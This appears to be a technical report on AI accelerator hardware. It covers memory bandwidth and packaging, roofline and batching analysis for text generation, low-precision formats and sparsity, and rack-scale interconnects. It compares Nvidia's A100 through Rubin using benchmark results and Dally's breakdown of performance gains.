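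HBM's wires carry data slowly compared with the 32 gigabits per second of the UCIe links described earlier. Slow wires suit DRAM's slow transistors and use little energy per bit, but a fast stack needs thousands of them, and an ordinary substrate has no room for that many. Each Rubin processor die exchanges data with four stacks over 8,192 wires. UCIe's figures imply about 56 data wires per millimetre of die edge on an ordinary substrate and about 330 on an interposer. The 8,192 wires would need 146 millimetres of edge on the substrate, more than the 118-millimetre perimeter of a die at the reticle limit. They need about 25 millimetres on an interposer.

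If Rubin's memory were elsewhere on the circuit board, moving data at 19.2 terabytes per second would take about 770 watts, assuming 5 picojoules per bit. An interposer needs less than 100 watts for the same traffic.

### The roofline model

Whether more bandwidth makes a program faster depends on how many operations the program performs on each byte it fetches. The roofline model expresses this in one formula:

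attainable speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph, attainable speed rises in a straight line as operations per byte increase, then levels off at the peak, like a sloping roof that meets a flat one. The point where they meet, called the ridge point, equals peak speed divided by memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B200 performs 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 8 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is 625 operations per byte, below which memory bandwidth limits its speed.

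Text generation falls far below it. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor must read all the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, reading them at 8 terabytes per second takes 8.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes 0.028 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling their number would make generation almost no faster. At Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second, reading the weights takes 3.6 milliseconds.

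Operators of AI services avoid much of this waste by batching, which means generating text for many users at once. The processor reads each weight once and uses it for every user in the batch, so operations per byte increase in proportion to the batch size. This is how batching affects the 70-gigabyte model on a B200, if reading the weights and doing the arithmetic overlap perfectly:

| Batch size | Reading weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second, all users |
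|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 0.028 | 114 |
| 32 | 8.75 | 0.90 | 3,660 |
| 313 | 8.75 | 8.76 | 35,700 |
| 1,000 | 8.75 | 28 | 35,700 |

Up to about 313 users, generating the extra tokens takes almost no extra time. Beyond that, compute is the limit, and adding users only makes each one wait longer.

### Why batching does not remove the memory limit

Real models benefit less than this table suggests. For each conversation, the accelerator also stores a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier text, and reads it again for every new token. Users cannot share this cache as they share the weights. In Yoon and colleagues' analysis of three models with 16-bit numbers, the part of the model that reads the cache performs only 8 to 12 operations per byte at any batch size, compared with Rubin's ridge point of 208 for 16-bit numbers.

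The cache also takes up memory. If each conversation needs one gigabyte, a B200 with 192 gigabytes can hold the 70-gigabyte model and 122 conversations. Each step then reads the whole memory, which takes 24 milliseconds, and the accelerator generates about 5,100 tokens per second, a seventh of the maximum in the table. A B300, which has 288 gigabytes at the same bandwidth, can hold 218 conversations but needs 36 milliseconds per step. It has 50% more memory than the B200 but generates only 19% more tokens per second. Rubin has the same capacity as the B300 and 2.4 times the bandwidth, so it generates 2.4 times as many tokens per second.

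Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. This reduces the benefit of batching, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If a model has e experts and each token uses k of them at random, a batch of b tokens uses on average

e × [1 − (1 − k/e)^b]

In a model with 128 experts that uses four per token, a batch of 32 tokens uses about 82 experts, each handling fewer than two tokens on average. The processor therefore reads most of the weights but hardly reuses them. When Yoon and colleagues ran such a model on an H100, the matrix circuits were less than 16% busy in the expert layers until each expert had enough tokens.

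Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* likewise describes text generation as limited by the memory system. Extra bandwidth helps less with training and with reading a user's prompt, because both process many tokens together and reuse each weight many times. The value of extra bandwidth therefore depends on how buyers use their accelerators.

### Five accelerators compared

The A100 figures below are for the 80-gigabyte version and come from Nvidia's datasheet. The figures for the H100, B200 and B300 (also called Blackwell Ultra) come from Wccftech, and the Rubin figures come from Nvidia's current specification. Peak speeds are for 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

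| Accelerator | Processor dies | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit peak (petaFLOP/s) | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Time to read 70 GB (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.6 (integers) | 306 | 34 |
| H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 | 2 | 597 | 21 |
| B200 | 2 | 192 | 8 | 5 | 625 | 8.8 |
| B300 | 2 | 288 | 8 | 5 | 625 | 8.8 |
| Rubin | 2 | 288 | 19.2 | 17.5 | 911 | 3.6 |

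From the A100 to Rubin, memory capacity grew 3.6 times, memory bandwidth 9.4 times and 8-bit computing speed 28 times. Engineers call memory's lag behind computing speed the memory wall. In data up to 2023, Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of AI accelerators doubled about every four years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. Bandwidth has grown much faster since the A100, with a doubling time of a little under two years.

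The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth also depends on the number format. In 16-bit operations, peak speed rose 12.8 times, from 0.312 petaFLOP/s on the A100 to 4 on Rubin, which is not much more than bandwidth grew. Since the H100, bandwidth has grown 5.7 times and 16-bit speed only four times. The gap has therefore kept widening mainly for low-precision work, where designers have added speed fastest. Low-precision numbers also take fewer bytes to read, which partly offsets the wider gap.

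Some of the growth in bandwidth comes from larger packages. The B200 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the H100, but only 1.2 times as much per processor die. Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the B200 with no more processor dies or memory stacks, so its gain is a better example of technical progress in memory and its connections.

Nvidia has changed Rubin's memory bandwidth several times. It first announced 13 terabytes per second in 2025, according to Wccftech. It later raised the figure to 22, at which the example token would have taken 3.2 milliseconds, and in October 2026 lowered it to 19.2 (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*). ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports that the number of stacks stayed at eight and the speed per wire fell from about 10.75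 to 9.375 gigabits per second. Nvidia also reduced NVLink from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second but left peak compute unchanged. In servers with eight Rubin GPUs, memory bandwidth is lower still, at about 16 terabytes per second per GPU. A forecast based on peak compute would have missed all these changes, although they directly affect the speed of text generation.

### Why HBM4 needs both better nodes and better packaging

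HBM4 doubles the number of data wires and changes the base die, which contains the circuits that send and receive data. Manufacturers used to make this die on the same kind of process as the memory above it. In HBM4, they can make it on a logic process, whose faster transistors can drive each wire at a higher speed. Embedded Design Blog lists 12-nanometre and 5-nanometre versions, and Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC also plans base dies on N3P, a version of its N3 node. TSMC says such base dies allow speeds well above 10 gigabits per second per wire, which it calls unheard of in traditional DRAM.

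A memory stack's bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the speed of each wire. A newer node raises the speed per wire through faster transistors in the base die, and a better package raises the number of wires through finer wiring. With 2,048 wires at HBM2's speed, a stack would deliver 0.6 terabytes per second. With 1,024 wires at Rubin's speed, it would deliver 1.2 terabytes per second, and with 2,048 wires at Rubin's speed, it delivers 2.4. Crediting the whole gain to either nodes or packaging is therefore partly arbitrary.

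Rubin shows that HBM4 works in volume. According to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, Nvidia ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, each with 576 HBM4 stacks.

### TSMC's projection of 34 times the bandwidth

TSMC expects the bandwidth of the largest packages to grow 34-fold between 2024 and 2029. The 2024 package has eight HBM3 stacks, and the 2029 package would have 24 stacks of HBM5E, which is three steps beyond HBM4. Each HBM3 stack provides 819 gigabytes per second, so the first package has 6.6 terabytes per second and the second would have about 223.

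The larger number of stacks accounts for a factor of three, so each stack would have to become 11.3 times as fast and deliver about 9.3 terabytes per second. If HBM5E doubled the interface again to 4,096 wires, each wire would have to carry about 18 gigabits per second, almost twice the speed in Rubin. With 2,048 wires, each would have to carry about 36 gigabits per second.

Bandwidth has so far grown more slowly than this requires. Rubin has eight stacks, like the 2024 package, but 2.9 times its bandwidth. That is growth of about 71% a year, and reaching 34 times the 2024 bandwidth by 2029 would now take about 126% a year. Supply is another obstacle. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with less memory because HBM was scarce. One version had 192 gigabytes and used HBM4 instead of a newer type (Tom's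 Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*).

Bandwidth per dollar would also grow by far less than 34 times. Tom's Hardware expects such packages to cost about ten times as much as those of the mid-2020s. If so, a dollar would buy about 3.4 times as much bandwidth, an improvement of 28% a year. Since TSMC projects 48 times as many compute transistors in the same package, the ridge point would probably rise further.

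### Memory on the die, under the die or in the base die

Keeping data on the processor die avoids the package's limits. Nvidia sells racks of Groq 3 processors to work alongside Rubin, and each processor has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, according to Wccftech. It performs 1.2 petaFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so its ridge point is eight operations per byte, about a hundredth of Rubin's. But its memory is so small that holding the 70-gigabyte model takes 140 processors, and newer nodes will not reduce that number by much because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking.

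A manufacturer can also stack DRAM directly on a processor, so the memory connections no longer have to fit along the die's edge. But the processor heats the memory, and hot DRAM loses its charge faster, so it must be refreshed more often.

Custom HBM puts some processing into the base die, where it can use the bandwidth inside the stack. Extra bandwidth there helps only if the base die has enough compute to use it. Yoon and colleagues modelled an HBM4 version of Duplex, an earlier research design that quadruples the bandwidth inside each stack to 11 terabytes per second. Its base dies could perform only 1.9 operations per byte, but reading the KV cache requires at least eight. Compute therefore limited that task, which ran faster on the ordinary processor beside the stacks.

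Space in the base die is also limited. In CASCADE, a design by Yoon and colleagues, the processing cores and their SRAM occupy only 18 of the base die's 195 square millimetres. Most of the rest is taken up by vias, memory circuits, test circuits and links.

### When an ordinary substrate is enough

CASCADE, the array of 16 compute-enabled memory stacks discussed earlier for its low packaging cost, can use an ordinary substrate because most of its traffic is vertical. Each chiplet reads its own memory through the vias at 2.75 terabytes per second but exchanges intermediate results with its neighbours at only 128 gigabytes per second, about a twentieth of that rate. Two processor dies that share all their memory, as in Blackwell, cannot use an ordinary substrate.

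Yoon and colleagues put the cost of an ordinary substrate at half a cent per square millimetre and that of CoWoS-L at 39 cents. The ordinary substrate gave the cheapest package at bandwidths up to 128 gigabytes per second per die edge. Above that, the extra link circuits made the dies so much larger that CoWoS-R, which uses a polymer interposer, became cheaper. They estimate that a CASCADE package would cost $1,897 to make and the earlier design, which has faster links and more compute, $3,081. Both figures leave out the memory dies, so the percentage saving on a complete package would be smaller.

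In simulations, CASCADE generated up to 1.71 times as many tokens per second as Rubin and up to 3.74 times as many per joule, with less than a tenth of Rubin's 16-bit compute. The simulations assumed that Rubin had 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so Rubin's lower final figure would increase CASCADE's advantage. But most of CASCADE's designers work for SK hynix, which sells HBM, and nobody has built the design. CASCADE performed worse than Rubin on one model with short contexts and a batch of 32, and it still relies on Rubin to process prompts. When prompts were long and answers short, it reduced total response time by at most 11.3%.

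The choice of number format also favours CASCADE. The comparison used 16-bit weights throughout, because CASCADE would have difficulty converting compressed weights fast enough. Rubin can compute directly with 4-bit weights, which would reduce the bytes it reads for weights to a quarter and could eliminate much or all of CASCADE's speed advantage.

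## Designing chip, rack and software together

Rubin can compute directly with 4-bit weights, a gain that requires neither smaller transistors nor a larger package. Similar gains come from instructions that do more work at once, skipping zeros, faster links between packages, and software that spreads a model over many processors. A 4-bit circuit helps only if software can produce accurate 4-bit models, so companies increasingly design chips, racks and software together, which engineers call system co-design.

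### Matrix instructions

Before a processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. According to *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a presentation by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2024), this overhead takes 30 picojoules. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy goes to overhead.

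A matrix instruction incurs the overhead once for many operations. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, for example, takes 64 multiply-adds. At Dally's rates, 64 separate instructions would use 2,016 picojoules, while a single matrix instruction would use 126. AI benefits so much because neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications.

| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead as share of total energy |
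|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four 16-bit multiply-adds | 6 | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 160 | 16% |

Dally gives the overhead as 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The first two figures compare the overhead with the arithmetic alone, while the last two fit the overhead's share of the total, so the table uses that share throughout. The energy figures are for an old 45-nanometre process, and newer processes use less energy for both arithmetic and overhead. If the shares still hold, removing the remaining overhead would save at most about a fifth of the energy, so most of this gain has already happened.

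### How 4-bit numbers stay accurate

Using fewer bits per number cuts the energy of multiplication by a larger factor than the energy of storing and moving the numbers. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reports that a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. Using a quarter of the bits therefore cuts the multiplication energy by a factor of about 15, and the circuit's area by a factor of 12. The energy of storing and moving the numbers falls only by a factor of four.

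A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so one unusually large weight in a model can cause most of the others in its row to round to zero. Suppose a format has the whole numbers from −7 to 7, and software multiplies them by a scale factor to represent the weights. If the largest weight in a long row is 1.4, the scale factor has to be 0.2, and every weight between −0.1 and 0.1 becomes zero.

Block scaling limits this damage by giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor. In a group whose largest weight is 0.07, the steps can be 0.01, whatever the weights elsewhere in the row. Dally describes groups of 16 to 64 numbers. Smaller groups are more accurate but take more memory. With an 8-bit scale factor, each 4-bit number averages 4.5 bits in a group of 16 and 4.125 bits in a group of 64. The processor multiplies and adds the 4-bit numbers first, then applies the scale factors to the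 sum, which keeps the extra work small. On an Nvidia test chip, support for block scaling added 0.8% to energy use.

Software can also choose a scale factor that is too small for the largest values and clip them. This makes the few large values less accurate but gives the rest finer steps. Dally gives a method for finding the cut-off that minimises the total squared error.

The test chip ran BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, with negligible loss of accuracy. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, while Dally lists 9 trillion for the H100 at 8 bits. But the test chip covered only 0.153 square millimetres and ran at a very low voltage, and half of its input values were zero, so a complete accelerator would probably be less than ten times as efficient as the H100.

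Going below 4 bits is harder because each bit removed halves the number of available values. Dally compares the worst rounding errors of three 4-bit formats, ignoring signs: 33% for integers, 13% for floating-point numbers and 9% for logarithmic numbers. In the logarithmic format, each value is about 1.19 times the one before it. With three bits, either this ratio rises to 1.41 and the worst error to 17%, or the ratio stays the same and the largest value falls from 13 times the smallest to about three times. The scale factors also stay the same size, so going from 4 bits to 2 in groups of 16 reduces memory from 4.5 bits per number to 2.5, a saving of 44% rather than 50%.

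### Structured sparsity

Many weights in a trained model are close to zero, and software can set them to zero with little effect on the output. If the zeros fall at random, some circuits finish before others. Nvidia's A100 and H100 therefore require a fixed pattern: at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. The processor stores the other two with their positions and skips the rest, which doubles the H100's peak 8-bit speed from 2 petaFLOP/s to 4.

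Memory savings are smaller, because each stored weight needs two extra bits for its position. Four 8-bit weights shrink from 32 bits to 20, and four 4-bit weights from 16 to 12, so sparsity saves a smaller share of memory at lower precision. Developers get the doubled speed only if they prune the model to fit the pattern, and they often have to retrain it as well. Dally suggests removing more than half of the weights and also skipping zeros in the data that pass through the model.

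### Seventy-two GPUs in one domain

An H100 server has eight GPUs in its scale-up domain. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack, connected by copper cables to switches, so any GPU can send data to any other at full speed. Each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, which adds up to 130 terabytes per second for the rack. Together, the GPUs have 13.8 terabytes of memory, enough for 27 trillion 4-bit weights if it holds nothing else.

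Mixture-of-experts models benefit most from such a domain, because each layer sends every token to a few experts that may be on different GPUs. Suppose, in round numbers not taken from a particular model, that a model has 60 layers with 256 experts each, and every token uses eight experts per layer. Each token's intermediate result is 8,000 one-byte numbers, and each of the 72 GPUs generates text for 100 users.

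If the experts are spread over all 72 GPUs, the group processes 7,200 tokens at each step and each expert receives 225 on average. If every eight GPUs held their own copy of the model instead, each expert would receive only 25 tokens, and each GPU would have to read nine times as many expert weights. The larger group therefore makes much better use of memory bandwidth.

In return, the GPUs have to exchange more data. For each token and layer, a GPU sends 64,000 bytes to the experts and receives the same amount back. Each GPU also returns results for other GPUs' tokens, so it sends 128,000 bytes per token and layer, or 768 megabytes per step. NVLink, at 900 gigabytes per second, can send this in 0.85 milliseconds. InfiniBand, a common network between servers, would take 12.8 milliseconds at about 60 gigabytes per second per GPU, the speed given in *ChipLight*, a simulation study of training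 clusters (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). If reading the weights and the KV cache takes 10 milliseconds, communication adds 9% to the step over NVLink but more than doubles it over InfiniBand.

Good software can narrow the gap. When several of a token's experts are in the same server, it can send one copy there and combine the results before returning them, which would reduce the InfiniBand time to about 8 milliseconds. It can also split the users into two batches and compute one while exchanging data for the other. With perfect overlap, InfiniBand could just keep up in this example. But users who want faster text need shorter steps, which leave less computation to overlap with the communication. The value of a large domain therefore depends on how fast each user needs text.

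### Google's pods

Google connects its TPU v4 processors in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each processor links to six neighbours and opposite edges connect to each other. This arrangement can grow to thousands of processors without a large electrical switch. Optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another, let Google change how parts of the grid connect. Because moving the mirrors takes milliseconds, operators usually set the connections before training starts.

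Neighbouring processors in a torus can exchange data at full speed, but data for distant processors must pass through others on the way. In a 4 × 4 × 4 torus, a message between random processors crosses three links on average, so only a third of the total link bandwidth is available for such traffic. In a 16 × 16 × 16 torus, it crosses 12 links, and only a twelfth of the bandwidth is available. NVL72's switches let a GPU use all of its bandwidth for any destination. The torus therefore suits work that passes data around rings of neighbours, while the switches suit the scattered traffic between experts.

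Training often sends most of its data over a small number of links between neighbouring devices. Bai and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated training on 1,024 devices, but they had assumed that the devices communicate in rings, so the result partly follows from that assumption.

Public benchmarks do not show which design is better for inference. Google submitted no TPU to the MLPerf inference rounds published in September 2025 and April 2026, according to *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* (taekim). Google does take part in the training benchmark, and in November it published ten results from Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, and Nvidia's Blackwell systems (Google, 2026).

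### Light instead of copper

Copper links are cheap and reliable, but at NVLink's speeds they reach only a couple of metres, so longer links use optical fibre. Usually, the electrical signal crosses the circuit board to a pluggable module at the edge, which converts it into light. Co-packaged optics saves energy by moving the converter into the same package as the processor or switch, which shortens the electrical path to millimetres.

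TSMC says its version, COUPE, is twice as power-efficient as a pluggable module and has a tenth of the latency. These figures cover only the optical connection, and messages still wait at switches and travel through the fibre. TSMC planned to start production in 2026. Each of COUPE's modulators, the parts that put data onto the light, carries 200 gigabits per second, so matching NVLink's 900 gigabytes per second in one direction would take 36 of them.

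Optical links still need much more space on the edge of a die than links inside a package do for the same bandwidth. Bai and colleagues give 128 gigabytes per second per millimetre for co-packaged optics and 658 for a recent die-to-die link. They also studied how to divide traffic between the two. They simulated a cluster training a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters on dies equivalent to the H100's.

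Putting several dies in each package but keeping InfiniBand between packages brought only modest gains. The cluster could grow to about twice the size of an ordinary GPU cluster before communication limited its performance. With optical links added, it could grow much larger before reaching that limit. In the study's largest gain, the new design had 19.58 times the throughput of a conventional cluster, but communication had already slowed that conventional cluster badly.

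Bai and colleagues then kept the cluster's total computing power fixed and varied the number of dies per package from 4 to 64. Small packages achieved about the same throughput as large ones because optical links had reduced the slowdown from sending data between packages. Large packages made the cluster much cheaper because more of the traffic stayed inside them, so fewer expensive optical switches were needed. The largest packages are far beyond current manufacturing, though. Sixty-four dies of the H100's size would cover about 52,000 square millimetres, more than Cerebras's wafer-sized processor.

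If the simulation is right, performance can keep growing despite warping and poor yields in large packages, but working around these problems will cost more. That matters for Nvidia, whose Rubin Ultra package has reportedly shrunk. Yet the company plans to introduce optical links slowly. Patel and colleagues say it uses optics only where copper won't work. They expect Nvidia to keep copper inside every rack through the Feynman generation and use optics to connect eight racks into domains of 576 Rubin Ultra or 1,152 Feynman packages. They expect it to build the 576-package system only in small numbers, for testing.

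### Separate machines for reading and writing

Reading prompts requires mostly computing speed and generating answers requires mostly memory bandwidth, and the two jobs interfere with each other when one machine does both. With the 70-billion-weight model used earlier, a B200 takes at least 0.28 seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt. If it is already generating an answer for another user, that user's text would stop for that long, which is about 12 steps at 24 milliseconds each.

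Operators can avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate groups of GPUs, as Nvidia's Dynamo software does (NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* describes its use in MLPerf tests). The first group reads the prompt and sends the resulting KV cache to the second, which generates the answer. Sending a one-gigabyte cache at 60 gigabytes per second takes 17 milliseconds, far less time than reading the prompt again. Operators can then choose the batch size and type of processor separately for each job. They also have to balance the sizes of the two groups, because a service with long prompts and short answers needs a different mix from one with short prompts and long answers.

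Nvidia plans to split generation further between GPUs and its Groq 3 processors. GPUs would store and read the KV cache, which needs a lot of memory, while Groq 3 processors would hold the experts in their fast SRAM. Patel and colleagues consider Groq's processors uneconomical on their own for serving many users, but very fast for each user. Every token would have to travel between the two kinds of processor in every layer, so the network could become the new bottleneck.

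This design is a good example of progress without newer nodes or advanced packaging. Each Groq 3 is a single die made on Samsung's SF4 process. It uses no HBM and none of TSMC's N3 capacity, so Nvidia can sell it in addition to all the GPUs it can make.

### What the benchmarks show

Nvidia's 2024 presentation advertised Blackwell as "30X Inference". MLPerf is a useful check on such claims because its organiser, the industry consortium MLCommons, sets common rules and reviews the results, although the companies run the tests themselves. Per-GPU figures that Nvidia calculated from the September 2025 round imply a much smaller gain for the GB200 over the H200, an H100 with more memory. On the DeepSeek-R1 model, the GB200 was 3.2 times as fast when all requests were available at once, and 4.2 times as fast under limits on response time. MLCommons did not verify the H200 result.

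The results for Rubin in 2026 also vary widely:

| Test | Gain over the previous generation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Training v6.1 | up to 2× | Nvidia |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1 | 1.95× | HardverFokusz.hu |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1, best case | 3.7× | Nvidia |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, Kimi K3 model | over 10× per kilowatt | Nvidia |

The training figure comes from Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026), and the lower inference figure comes from HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). The tenfold gain holds in a narrow case, a test that required at least 50 tokens per second for each user. According to NVIDIA (2026), 48 GB300 GPUs met this requirement with 48 simultaneous requests and produced 2,210 tokens per second in total, while 32 Rubin GPUs handled 1,024 requests and produced 41,414. The Rubin system produced 11 times as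 many tokens per kilowatt and 28 times as many per GPU.

Rubin has only 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300's GPUs, so better hardware alone cannot explain such a gap. At the required speed, the GB300 system handled one request per GPU and could hardly use batching, whereas Rubin could batch 32 requests per GPU. If the required speed were lower, the GB300 could use larger batches too, and the gap would probably be much smaller. The Rubin result was still awaiting verification.

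Software improvements complicate comparisons between hardware generations. In April 2026, NVIDIA reported that GB300 systems were up to 2.7 times as fast as six months earlier, on the same hardware, in a DeepSeek-R1 test with limits on response time. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, the methods included separating prompt processing from generation, spreading experts over more GPUs and predicting several tokens at once. In the test without response-time limits, the best result rose 48%, from 5,842 tokens per second per GPU to about 8,650. By September, NVIDIA reported further gains of up to 1.6 times. Rißka, in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, likewise saw great potential in better software for existing AMD, Intel and Nvidia hardware. Early comparisons therefore understate what a new accelerator will eventually achieve, because its software is immature while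 engineers have been tuning the old one for a year.

Nvidia also reports that four GB300 racks together were nearly four times as fast as one, a scaling efficiency of 99%. This is weak evidence about the value of larger domains, because the racks can work on different requests and hardly need to communicate. Total throughput therefore depends heavily on the number of GPUs entered, which is how AMD could take first place on DeepSeek-R1 with a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs. None of these speedups is adjusted for price, so they do not show how much more computation a dollar buys.

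### Heat, failures and the Kyber rack

Copper links are short, so the GPUs in a large domain have to sit close together, which concentrates heat. Dally lists 11.3 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.4 per GPU. Nvidia's Rubin entry in MLPerf Endpoints lists 100.9 kilowatts for 32 GPUs, or about 3.2 each. At that rate, a full rack of 72 would need about 227 kilowatts of power and cooling. Air cannot carry that much heat away from one rack, so operators need liquid cooling and buildings designed for it.

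Large domains are also more exposed to failures. If each GPU works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a rack of 72 has every GPU working 93% of the time, a domain of 144 has every GPU working 87% of the time, and a domain of 576 only 56%. Operators can keep some GPUs as spares, but they still have to pay for them.

Wiring has caused the most visible trouble so far. Nvidia's Kyber rack would double the domain to 144 packages, and linking them would take more than 20,000 cables. Nvidia chose a midplane instead, a large circuit board between the GPUs and the switches. According to Tom's Hardware, trade analysts describe a board of almost a square metre, made by pressing three 26-layer sections into one with 78 layers. Its traces are no more than 25 micrometres apart, and their electrical properties have to stay within 5% of the target for fast signals to get through.

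In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that difficulties in making this board had delayed Kyber by more than a year, to 2028. Nvidia denied the delay, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). SemiAnalysis says Nvidia also dropped a temporary alternative, which would have joined two of the existing 72-package racks back to back, because large customers objected to the unusual design and the work of operating it. The 576-package system with optical links may also arrive late or only in small numbers.

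If these reports are right, Nvidia's largest widely available domain in 2027 will still have 72 packages, as many as the GB200 rack. 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* that SemiAnalysis thinks this gives AMD's MI500X and Google's TPU v8i a chance to overtake Rubin Ultra in domain size.

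## How much each source has contributed

If AI hardware no longer depends mainly on smaller transistors, other sources must have kept delivering gains. Testing this means dividing an accelerator's total improvement among its causes. Their effects multiply, so a processor with twice the silicon and three times the speed per square millimetre is six times as fast. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so each cause's share is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total improvement. A factor of four therefore counts twice as much as a factor of two.

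### Dally's 5,000-fold gain

The best-known breakdown comes from Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. He compares the K20X, a 2012 GPU that performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, which performs 20,000 trillion. This is an increase of about 5,000 times, or slightly more than a doubling every year. He attributes it to five sources, whose factors multiply to 4,800.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share | Factor in dense bit-operations | Share |
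|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 | 41% | 4 | 24% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 30% | 12.5 | 44% |
| Process node | 3 | 13% | 3 | 19% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 8% | not counted | – |
| Die size | 2 | 8% | 2 | 12% |
| Total | 4,800 | 100% | 300 | 100% |

The two right-hand columns adjust for the different operations that the K20X and the B200 perform. The K20X's figure is for 32-bit numbers, while the B200's is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the processor can skip half of the weights. Counting bit-operations removes a factor of eight from the format gain. A factor of four remains because multipliers shrink faster than the number of bits, so more of them fit on a die. Leaving out sparsity is also reasonable, since Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that nobody used Nvidia's sparse weights. The datasheet speeds agree with the adjusted total.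 The K20X performs 126 trillion bit-operations per second and the B200 about 40,000 trillion, 317 times as many.

By either measure, new nodes account for less than a fifth of the gain, and packaging accounts for even less. Packaging's only contribution in the table is the factor of two that Dally calls "die size". This factor really comes from putting two dies in one package, since each is about as large as the H100's single die. Formats and instructions together account for about 70%. Dally's breakdown is therefore good evidence that most of the gain came from sources other than new nodes, but not that packaging took their place. However, peak speed doesn't reflect faster memory, which is one of packaging's main benefits.

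In an earlier version of the breakdown, reported by Merritt (2023) in *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally attributed a 1,000-fold gain up to the H100 to factors of 16 from formats, 12.5 from instructions, 2 from sparsity and 2.5 from the process. Comparing the two versions shows that the step from the H100 to the B200 added factors of 2 from formats, 2 from the second die and 1.2 from the process, with nothing from instructions or sparsity. Packaging contributed 44% of the gain in that step, as much as formats did.

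Much of the increase also required more electricity. Dally estimates that energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, which implies that power per GPU rose fourfold. He expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to improve efficiency by another factor of ten.

### From the H100 to Blackwell on almost the same node

Blackwell is close to a natural experiment, because Nvidia doubled the silicon and barely changed the node. The H100 uses TSMC's 4N process and Blackwell uses 4NP, which *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (Smith, 2024) describes as a higher-performing version of the same node. The figures below are for 16-bit numbers without sparsity.

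| Accelerator | Speed (teraFLOP/s) | Power (watts) | Speed relative to H100 | Speed per watt relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 700 | 1 | 1 |
| B100 | 1,800 | 700 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| GB200's GPU | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 and has 1.97 times the silicon, so speed per square millimetre rose by only 15%. The increase is 28% for the faster version in the GB200. When Nvidia announced the B200 without a price, TechInsights' *Blackwell Sets New AI Performance Bar* suggested that the package would cost twice as much as the H100. At that price, a dollar would have bought 14% more 16-bit computing with the B200 than with the H100.

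NVIDIA's datasheet lists an eight-GPU B200 board at 36 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, or 4.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU, but this assumes sparsity. Dividing it by the H100's dense speed would overstate the B200's speedup as 4.5 times instead of 2.3 times.

Energy efficiency improved far more than speed per square millimetre. At the same 700 watts, the B100 is 1.8 times as fast as the H100. Smith concludes that almost all of this gain must come from better architecture, since the node is nearly the same, but some of it probably comes from the extra silicon. The B100 reaches 80% of the B200's speed with 70% of its power, which suggests that Nvidia saves energy by running two dies more slowly instead of one at full speed. The second die is therefore worth more to a buyer with a limited electricity supply than the speed per square millimetre suggests.

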